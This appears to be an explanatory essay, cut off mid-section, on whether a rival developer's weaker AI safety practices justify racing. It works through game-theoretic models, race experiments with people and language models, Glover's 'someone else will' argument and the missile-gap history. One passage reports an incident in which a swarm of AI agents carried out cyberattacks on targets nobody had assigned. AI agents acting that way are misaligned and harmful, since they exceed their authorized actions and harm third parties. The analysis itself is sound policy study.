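# Claims About Rivals' Safety Practices in AI Policy Arguments

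## What is the argument from a rival's weaker safety practices?

The rival-safety argument in AI policy is that we should build faster, or accept fewer limits, to stay ahead of a competitor that is less careful than we are. Frontier developers, which build the most capable AI models of their time, make this argument about one another, and governments make it about other countries. Safety practices are whatever a developer does to prevent harm, including testing its models, securing them against theft, monitoring their use, and setting rules for when to stop. They also include safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, which stop a model from causing harm or being used to cause it. Some developers also publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them.

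*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the American company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, contains a short version of the argument. Anthropic believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history but builds it anyway, which it calls a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than leave it to "developers less focused on safety". Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, quoted the passage as the company's rationale. The argument depends on two claims, that powerful AI is coming anyway and that others would build it less carefully. Together they support having a place at the frontier, which is a weaker conclusion than that a company should go faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the stronger conclusion in *We Must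 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that the company's strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

### The six premises

Acceleration means building or releasing more capable systems sooner than one otherwise would, including by dropping safety steps or resisting rules. A complete argument for it from a rival's carelessness has six premises:

1. The rival will build the technology whatever we do.
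2. Its safety practices are weaker than ours.
3. Those weaker practices make serious harm likelier if the rival leads.
4. Our going faster keeps the rival from leading.
5. Going faster costs less safety than it gains.
6. No other response does better.

If any one of these premises is false, the conclusion does not follow. But in public debates about safety, people usually argue only about the second, whether the rival is less careful, and take the others for granted.

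When someone claims that a rival will build the technology whatever we do, the rival's money, chips and researchers show that it could carry on alone, but not that it would carry on at the same pace. Its present speed is poor evidence of that, because it may partly be a reaction to ours. Even a rival that is certain to succeed eventually may take years longer if nobody is competing with it. International relations scholars call this kind of reaction a security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety look threatening to the other, which responds in kind. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, apply the idea to the United States and China, where each country's extra investment signals aggressive intent to the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can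 do most of what people do) raises the chance that opponents race too.

Claiming that a rival's safety practices are weaker is a comparison, so it requires the same measurements on both sides. Speakers tend to bring evidence about the rival but take their own side's practices on trust. Anthropic's history shows why that is risky. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, as several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. In November 2026, *The MisAnthropic Statement* made much the same charge against Anthropic, saying that it "is not a safe AI company" and is racing to build self-improving AI first. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the competing developer xAI. Neither charge is a measurement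 of safety practices, and comparisons also go out of date. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

To connect weak practices with serious harm, a speaker has to show that the missing precautions work. A developer that skips a useless test is no more dangerous for skipping it, and weaker practices make little difference to a danger that nobody yet knows how to prevent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI because the techniques for keeping control will not be ready in time. Someone who holds that view has little reason to prefer a careful developer to a careless one.

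Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts the safety gap and the harm that follows from it into a formula. Two developers race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy spends I and, if its system is safe, wins a prize worth V. If the system is unsafe, the catastrophe costs each developer D, whoever caused it. Let p be the chance that one's own system is safe and q the chance that the rival's is. Deploying first is then worth pV − (1 − p)D − I. Coming second brings no prize and a full share of the rival's risk, −(1 − q)D. Subtract the second from the first, and the advantage of deploying first is

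pV − I + D(p − q).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units, and a developer puts its own chance of safety at 90% and its rival's at 80%. The premium is then 100 units. If the two estimates are equal, the premium is zero and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the comparison. So the developers who most fear a catastrophe, and are surest of their own care, have the strongest incentive to race. Because p and q are only beliefs, two developers can each think they are the more careful one and both act on the premium, although at most one of them can be right. Tan's model also assumes the first premise, since the rival is already racing when the game begins.

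Whether going faster would keep the rival from leading depends on how long a lead lasts. Arbel and Tokson think leads in AI are short because knowledge leaks. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, but competitors could tell from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a competitor's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has documented distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If a leader's progress also speeds up the rival, acceleration widens the gap less than it seems to, and the careless developer gets the dangerous technology sooner.

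Arbel and Tokson grant that some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, because they rest on industrial capacity and know-how that are hard to copy. The larger disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that once this begins, even a small lead can only grow. Arbel and Tokson, writing in May 2026, expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let others catch up. By September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement had started across the industry. Whether leads grow faster than knowledge spreads to rivals is therefore no longer a hypothetical question, but it is still open.

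Moving faster reduces safety even for a careful developer. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, losing a year to haste could leave the risk much higher. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also divert resources from safety research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about these risks, offered an analogy in a 2023 essay for TIME. A crowd stands on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and one person reasons that the ice may break if he sprints, but that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might go for it. Even if he is right about Bob, the ice may still break when he sprints.

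*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's previous choice and to their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. People playing a game may behave very differently from a company or a ministry. But if the result carries over, a developer that speeds up to get ahead of a careless rival makes that rival more careless. Any break-even calculation of how wide the safety gap must be to justify acceleration should include this reaction.

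The last premise is that no other response works better than going faster. The first five premises, even if true, show only that going faster is better than carrying on as before. Grace mentions talking to rivals, making commitments that others can verify, and lobbying governments for regulation and agreements. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment, or having the winner share the prize. Ruling out these alternatives requires evidence about whether they have worked elsewhere and whether anyone could verify compliance.

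### Hostile rivals and lost markets

Two other arguments often accompany this one. The argument from hostility is that the rival would deliberately use powerful AI against us. When Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause might leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", he was worried about who would control AI, which is a different problem from AI escaping its makers' control. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the underlying view that whoever builds sufficiently advanced AI first gains overwhelming power and keeps the AI under control.

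One way to tell the two arguments apart is to imagine that the rival's safety practices improve. This should reassure anyone who feared an accident, but not anyone who feared conquest, who may worry more because a hostile power is more formidable with reliable AI. Formal models of races can also separate these factors. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), for example, treats the enmity between two states and the severity of the trade-off between safety and performance as separate variables.

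The market argument is that the rival will take the customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. That gives Anthropic's shareholders a reason to want speed, but the public needs a further reason because, as Grace remarks, it may not matter much to most people if Meta beats Microsoft. People also suspect commercial motives behind calls for restraint. When American executives asked for a slowdown in September 2026, *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, concluded that their real aim was to maintain market dominance.

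A speaker can shift from one argument to another within a few sentences. A lobbyist might tell a committee that Chinese laboratories release models with hardly any safeguards, that an authoritarian state must not set the rules for this technology, and that Congress should therefore override the state laws that are costing American companies business. The first claim is about carelessness, the second about hostility, and the third about markets. Even if all the facts are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the state laws may be part of what makes the American companies more careful.

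Real cases don't always separate a rival's carelessness from its hostility. Tan lists three executives who justify acceleration by a belief in their own superior safety. One is Sam Altman of OpenAI, listed for the view that democratic, US-led AGI is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives. As Tan reports it, that is an argument about hostility. Amodei's November essay contains both kinds of reasoning. He disclaims any rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, then says a few paragraphs later that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. The two statements are compatible because the first is about careless builders and the second is about powerful ones. None of the statements by officials and lobbyists that Arbel and Tokson collect on the race with China compares the two countries' safety practices.

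### What "less safe" can refer to

Even when a speaker does mean safety, "they are less safe than we are" can mean several things. It can be about the developer's practices, such as whether it tests before release if a model can help with biological weapons, or about how the released model behaves when somebody asks for that help. It can be about capabilities, since a model that refuses nothing but knows little may be less dangerous than a highly capable one that usually refuses. It can also be about what the developer's leaders want, which outsiders mostly infer, or it can be a forecast of what the developer will do.

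Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. In 2026, in what Amodei calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident does not by itself show that OpenAI's practices are worse than its competitors'. Amodei, who runs one of those competitors, advised against treating it as the failure of one company, because similar though less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Open-weight models raise another difficulty because anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters, so a user may remove safeguards that the developer built with care. Any resulting harm then reflects the decision to release the weights, which is itself a safety practice, more than the quality of the safeguards.

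The forecast matters most to the argument because the danger of a careless rival lies in how it would behave once it was ahead, with systems more powerful than today's. Nobody can observe that behavior yet. The rival's present practices are a guide, but companies rewrite their policies, and if the race experiment is any indication, they also become more or less careful depending on their position in the race.

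### What people conclude from it

Speakers have drawn at least five conclusions from the claim that a rival is less careful about safety. One is that their own side should move faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is unusual in stating the trade-off openly, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". President Trump was blunter, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Another conclusion is that regulation should be lighter. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would give up the competitive edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves. As reported, neither Trump nor Johnson gave evidence about China's safety practices, though other people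 reach the same conclusions from claims about those practices.

Export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to the rival, slow the rival down without requiring anyone at home to speed up. Both export controls and joint restraint make sense only if the rival's progress depends partly on what we do, so a government that relies on export controls cannot also hold the first premise in its strongest form. Amodei's plan of September 2026 starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then adds common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally attempts to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He would keep the export controls in the meantime.

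The remaining conclusion is to help the rival become safer by publishing techniques it can adopt or sharing information about incidents. This addresses the second premise directly, and it is an obvious thing to try for anyone worried only about accidents. Someone who also considers the rival hostile will hesitate, because the techniques that keep an AI system under control make it more useful to whoever controls it.

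## When would a less careful rival be a reason to go faster?

A less careful rival is a reason to go faster only if taking the lead from it prevents more danger than the race creates. Whether it does depends on a few quantities, which can be combined in a short calculation.

### The break-even condition

Suppose two developers are competing, and one of them will be in the lead when AI becomes capable of causing a catastrophe. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if we lead, b the chance if the rival leads, and q our chance of leading. (These letters are separate from the ones in Tan's formula.) The total risk is

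qa + (1 − q)b.

Racing raises our chance of leading by D. It also adds x to our own risk, because we test less and release sooner, and y to the rival's, because the rival hurries in response. The total risk becomes

(q + D)(a + x) + (1 − q − D)(b + y).

This is lower than before only if

D(b − a) > (q + D)x + (1 − q − D)y.

The left side is the gain from racing, which is the safety gap multiplied by the chance that racing changes who leads. The right side is the danger that racing adds, averaged over the two possible leaders. Racing adds this danger in every case, including those where we would have led anyway, but it brings a gain only when it changes who leads.

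Suppose the risk is 5% if we lead and 15% if the rival leads, and racing would raise our chance of leading from 50% to 60%. With no side effects, racing cuts the total risk from 10% to 9%. But if haste adds 2 percentage points to our risk and 1 to the rival's, racing raises the total to 10.6%, even though the rival's initial risk is three times ours. With those side effects, racing breaks even only if the rival's initial risk is 21%, more than four times ours.

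Changing the assumptions can reverse the answer again:

| Effect of racing | Total risk (10% without racing) |
|---|---|
| Our chance of leading rises 10 points, no side effects | 9.0% |
| It rises 10 points, with 2 points added to our risk and 1 to the rival's | 10.6% |
| It rises 20 points, with the same side effects | 9.7% |
| It rises 10 points, with 1 point added to our risk and none to the rival's | 9.6% |
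| It does not rise, because the rival speeds up just as much, with the same side effects | 11.5% |

The last row shows the likely result when each developer believes it is the careful one and both race. The break-even point for the rival's risk also depends on our starting position. It rises from 21% to 24% if we already have an 80% chance of leading, because most of the added danger is then our own, and falls to 17% if we have only a 10% chance.

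All these figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones to within a few percentage points. But in the example, one or two points of added risk determine whether racing helps or harms. Evidence that the rival is less careful is therefore far from enough to show that we should speed up.

### Hostility, war and second place

The condition counts only catastrophes. Someone who fears the rival's power will count the rival's lead as a loss even if no catastrophe follows. In the example with side effects, racing becomes worthwhile once living under the rival's dominance is about 7% as bad as a catastrophe. So a modest fear of domination can justify racing when the risk of catastrophe alone would not.

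Other omissions count against racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds the danger of war, which could break out even if no AI escapes control. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may be quick to attack in a crisis, and a race would encourage both sides to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two states could each believe they would win.

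The condition also leaves out what happens after somebody takes the lead. A careless rival that comes second may still build the same dangerous system a year later. Leading reduces the risk only if the leader can use that time to prevent this, or to make the technology safer for whoever builds it next.

### How competition erodes safety

The condition takes the side effects as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models them as a result of the competition itself. In the model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

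A successful project is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore holds back as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety to 0.6.

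Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three states of knowledge. When the maximum capability is 2, so that ability can matter up to twice as much as skipping every precaution, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone's is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
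| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, a race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand. Teams that don't know their position gain little by cutting precautions slightly, while teams that know they are neck and neck gain a lot. The exception is that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low, though knowing nothing is still at least as safe as either.

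This finding is about capabilities, so it gives no reason to keep safety practices secret, though inspecting those practices might reveal how far along a developer is. All the teams in the model follow the same rule, so none is careless by nature. When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker ones take more risks because they are weaker. If real developers behave this way, some of the carelessness people attribute to a rival's character comes from its weaker position, and would lessen if the pressure on it did.

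Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to test a way of reducing that pressure. Every developer pledges to give a share of any enormous profits to good causes, so losing the race would be less bad. If the winner gives away half, and all the developers value the donations as highly as their own profits, the effective enmity halves. Developers gain most from such a pledge when the competition is most dangerous. But they also have to trust that the winner will keep the pledge, and a company that had just won the race might be powerful enough to break it.

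### Is anyone forced to race?

People often defend racing by saying that we do better by going faster whatever the rival does. That is true of a classic arms race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a version in which arming costs 1 unit and a side that arms alone takes 10 units from the other. Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither armed.

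Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of destroying everything, at a cost of 10 units to each side. Our average payoffs become:

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| We build | −6 | −1 |
| We hold back | −10 | 0 |

Now each side's best move is to do what the other does. If both are holding back, neither gains by starting to build, so restraint can last if each trusts the other to keep holding back.

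Grace says her payoffs are made up, and with a lower chance of destruction the game turns back into an arms race. With her payoffs, this happens below 45%, far above the 5–10% chance of human extinction that she gives as the median researcher's estimate. But if destruction means a loss of 100 units, which is not excessive for extinction, the threshold falls to about 8%. The game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger, so the side effects in the break-even condition are zero. This favors racing, because once the rival is certain to build, building too is the better choice up to a 90% chance of destruction, however large the loss from destruction.

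*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model with a similar structure. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing one has none, but racing against a state that has paused improves the odds of winning. The most important factor is how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, compared with how good a safe victory would be.

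For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the formulas give a first threshold of about 1.6. If both states think a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause. A state will pause while the other races only if it thinks the ratio is at least about 8.9. Between these thresholds, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. When one state is well ahead, the leader may also pause while the laggard keeps racing, because the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

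This contradicts the claim that self-interest always favors racing. It does not contradict critics of a one-sided pause, such as the American Enterprise Institute, which warned that one would "hand an enormous advantage to China", because a state that pauses alone does worse than one that races over much of the range. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the authors are open about the model's limits. Each state decides only once and cannot choose to continue with greater care. Both states run the same 15% risk when they race, so the model does not include a less careful rival.

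Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more plausible because experts, governments and the public have grown more worried since 2023. But public worry is weak evidence of what decision-makers think, and President Trump's September 2026 rejection of a slowdown is evidence against the claim.

The fact that developers are racing does not establish what their interests are. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. No city can learn what is inside its own horse from how fast the others are moving.

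### The best case for racing

The case for racing is strongest when only careful developers would slow down. Grace reports a version of this argument from the writer Scott Alexander, who says that pressure to slow down would work mainly on the United States and on the companies most willing to listen, so reckless developers would get there first. If the rival is already going as fast as it can, our speeding up cannot make it go faster, so y is close to zero. We may also be able to speed up without dropping precautions, for example by buying more computing power, which would keep x small. When x and y are both small, a modest safety gap is enough to justify going faster.

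A developer might even plan to use its lead to work on safety. It would race until its systems were close to dangerous capability, then stop and study those systems, the most relevant ones, while its rivals were still catching up. If this worked, x would be negative, because gaining the lead would make the developer safer. In the example, if this cut our own risk by 1 point and the rival didn't react, the total would fall to 8.4%. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the idea some support, because in the model a leader's safety rises with the size of its lead.

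The plan depends on getting a large lead and then being willing to give it up. A race that starts near parity may also end near parity, which is the most dangerous position in that model. A developer that stops with a rival close behind also has to resist its original argument for going faster, because the rival is still careless.

Even when there is a good case for racing, another option may be better. In the example, lowering the rival's risk from 15% to 13% by sharing safety techniques would do as much good as racing with no side effects. Grace worked through a more elaborate case in which the rival puts everything into speed and is also more likely to misuse success. Putting everything into safety cuts our chance of winning from 50% to zero, but half the benefit of our safety work reaches the rival, and this is still the best choice. She concludes only that the answer is sensitive to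 numbers nobody knows well, not that slowing down is always right. The unknowns she lists in her TIME essay include how much extra time would improve safety and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

### What people and language models chose

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* bears on whether one competitor's haste makes the other hurry. Each player ran an imaginary company against one opponent and, in every round, chose either Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

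If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The player who finished ahead won a much larger prize of 100 units, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had played Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had played it less often.

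Among the 338 people analyzed, the average rate of Unsafe choices was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%. A separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 80–90% higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers looked for this pattern after their original predictions failed, and they warn against treating it as proof of causation. Still, it is some evidence that y is above zero.

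The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only barely (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction. The game also had no shared catastrophe, since a setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risks. Nobody could have raced to protect both sides from a careless opponent, so the experiment tests how people respond to competition but doesn't test the rival-safety argument.

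Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The co-authors include the two researchers behind the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. It was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 56% for people.

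The models also differed in what their choices depended on. The opponent's last move carried about half the weight in predicting the choices of people and of Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was in front. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often when it was last (87%) as when it was in front (84%).

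These rates do not rank the companies by safety, and they are little evidence of how companies behave. Telling a model that it represented a daring executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 points. It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues checked this thoroughly for only one small model, which was not among those compared. That model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The result is a warning to anyone who plans to let AI agents make competitive decisions, because the agents' behavior may depend heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt.

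### "If I don't, someone else will"

An engineer or executive may argue more simply that refusing to build a dangerous system is pointless because someone else will build it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", later published in Polish (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that another candidate would take the job. But a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could make the same excuse.

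Glover takes the excuse seriously because he judges actions by their consequences. He rejects the usual retort, "what if everyone did that?", because following it can lead to terrible results when others act differently. A state that ignores how others will react might disarm alone and be destroyed as a result. Defenders of racing can fairly make the same point about a one-sided pause.

Glover answers that the excuse usually overlooks side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do something more useful, which the person who takes it instead might not have done. Refusing on principle may make the work less respectable among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against it. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to keep up a deception that may spread to the rest of their life. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many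 others make the same one, as when people abandon a currency because others are doing so. But he admits that side effects don't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may have a good case for taking the job.

A developer who argues that a rival would do the work less safely is claiming more than the scientist, who says only that someone else would do the same thing. In the break-even condition, "the same thing" means that a equals b, so the gain from racing is zero and any side effect makes racing harmful. The scientist's excuse might therefore defend joining a project that would go ahead regardless, but it cannot defend speeding the project up. To defend that, the developer needs evidence that the replacement would be worse by enough to outweigh the side effects. The same applies to Anthropic's view that its own restraint would achieve little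 unless others joined in.

Some philosophers object that consequences are not all that matters. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's notes for an ethics course, connects Glover's paper with an example from Bernard Williams. A captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought it mattered that Jim himself would be the killer, which a count of deaths leaves out. On this view, an engineer has a particular responsibility for what she builds, and a rival's worse conduct doesn't remove it. This view has some force, but it becomes harder to accept as the number of lives at stake grows.

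Another objection is that not doing one's share can be unfair, and therefore wrong, even when the outcome would be the same. Glover replies that a person who stops helping to push a car makes the others push harder, while a person who doesn't vote puts no extra burden on other people. AI developers are more like the people pushing the car, because if several of them are holding back and one speeds up, restraint becomes harder for the rest.

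Glover also considers what would happen if people generally believed that an otherwise wrong act is acceptable whenever it makes no difference. They would use this belief to excuse all sorts of terrible behavior, which might be a reason to keep the idea secret even if it were true. Companies and governments make the rival-safety argument in public, where every competitor can respond by claiming to be the careful one.

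## Why did the United States believe in a missile gap, and how was the belief corrected?

In the late 1950s, many American officials, politicians and voters believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Politicians called this difference the missile gap and used it to argue for building American missiles faster. Intelligence analysts expected the Soviet advantage to peak in mid-1961, but at that point the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers and the United States was ahead. Although the belief concerned a rival's strength rather than its carelessness, the US government has since released the secret estimates behind it, so historians can compare what officials thought with what was true.

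### Sputnik and the Gaither report

The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test on 26 August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Meanwhile, American rockets were failing in public. US analysts had expected the first usable Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. They then revised the estimate to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

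In November a committee led by Rowan Gaither gave President Eisenhower a secret report on how well the country could withstand a Soviet attack. The committee feared that a surprise missile strike on American bomber bases could leave the United States unable to retaliate. Its conclusions soon became public, and Democrats who hoped to win the presidency in 1960 used them.

A similar alarm about Soviet bombers had only just ended. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes it in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new long-range bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many, added guesses about the factory's floor space and shifts, and predicted a fleet of at least 500 within a few years. CIA economists then looked at the numbers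 painted on the planes' tails and found that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten. After Sputnik, analysts could explain the missing bombers by supposing that the Soviets had switched to missiles. Kaplan thinks they simply reused the bomber figure of 500 for missiles.

### The forecasts and the missiles

Secondary accounts agree on the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles but not on when they were expected. In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (December 1957), analysts expected the Soviets to have up to 10 missiles between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They thought the Soviets could have 100 about a year later and 500 two or at most three years after the first 10, which means between mid-1960 and mid-1962. An internal review of 1968, released in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), gives mid-1960 to mid-1961, which leaves out the third year. Kaplan cites a November 1957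 estimate that gave the end of 1962, or the end of 1961 if the Soviets rushed. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* shows that by August 1958 the date had slipped to 1961, or 1962 at the latest.

The table sets the main forecasts beside the number of launchers that the CIA later worked out the Soviets had deployed.

| Estimate | Date forecast | Main forecast | Air Force forecast | Deployed |
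|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1960 to mid-1962 | 500 possible | No separate figure | 4 in mid-1960, 38 in mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | 1961, or 1962 at the latest | 500 possible | No separate figure | 4 in mid-1961, 38 in mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | At least 120 | 4 |
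| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150–300 | About 550 | 91 |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 | Not given | 4 in mid-1961 |

The figures from 1957 and 1958 count missiles that the Soviet Union could have had, while the later ones count missiles on launchers that it probably would have. According to Greg Thielmann's retrospective for the Arms Control Association, *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States put its first ICBM into service in September 1959 and never had fewer deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

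### How better evidence arrived

From 1956 the CIA flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union. The planes photographed the missile test sites but missed most of the places where the Soviets might have put operational missiles. Eisenhower stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy because the Soviets were protesting and he hoped for an arms agreement. The flights ended when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. Its targets included Plesetsk, where the Soviets were building their first ICBM base.

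In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, but they were less detailed, and covering enough territory took another year of missions. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing and had hardly any ICBMs. American analysts also detected tests of two new Soviet missiles. The tests suggested that the Soviets might not deploy many of their first ICBM, which needed enormous support facilities and a fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better missile.

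In June 1961, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, though analysts could not confirm the location of a single one outside the test range. Satellite photographs taken that summer showed that many suspected bases were not missile bases or that construction had barely begun. On 21 September the intelligence agencies cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and predicted little growth in the next few months, though the Air Force still dissented. Four days later Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist who had done much to promote the missile gap, published the new figures.

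### Why the forecasts were so high

The early figures described what the Soviet Union could do. In December 1957, analysts wanted to know whether Soviet industry could support a large missile force, so they used 500 missiles as a test case. They wrote that the number was arbitrary and that they had no evidence the Soviets were planning such a program. A footnote to the 1958 estimate repeated the warning. Worst-case estimates like this one, which describe the most a rival could do, can be useful in military planning. But politicians who quoted the number in public presented it as a prediction of what the Soviets would do.

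Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets probably would do. Senators were suspicious. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a joint hearing that month, demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed, and the committees questioned CIA Director Allen Dulles until the evening.

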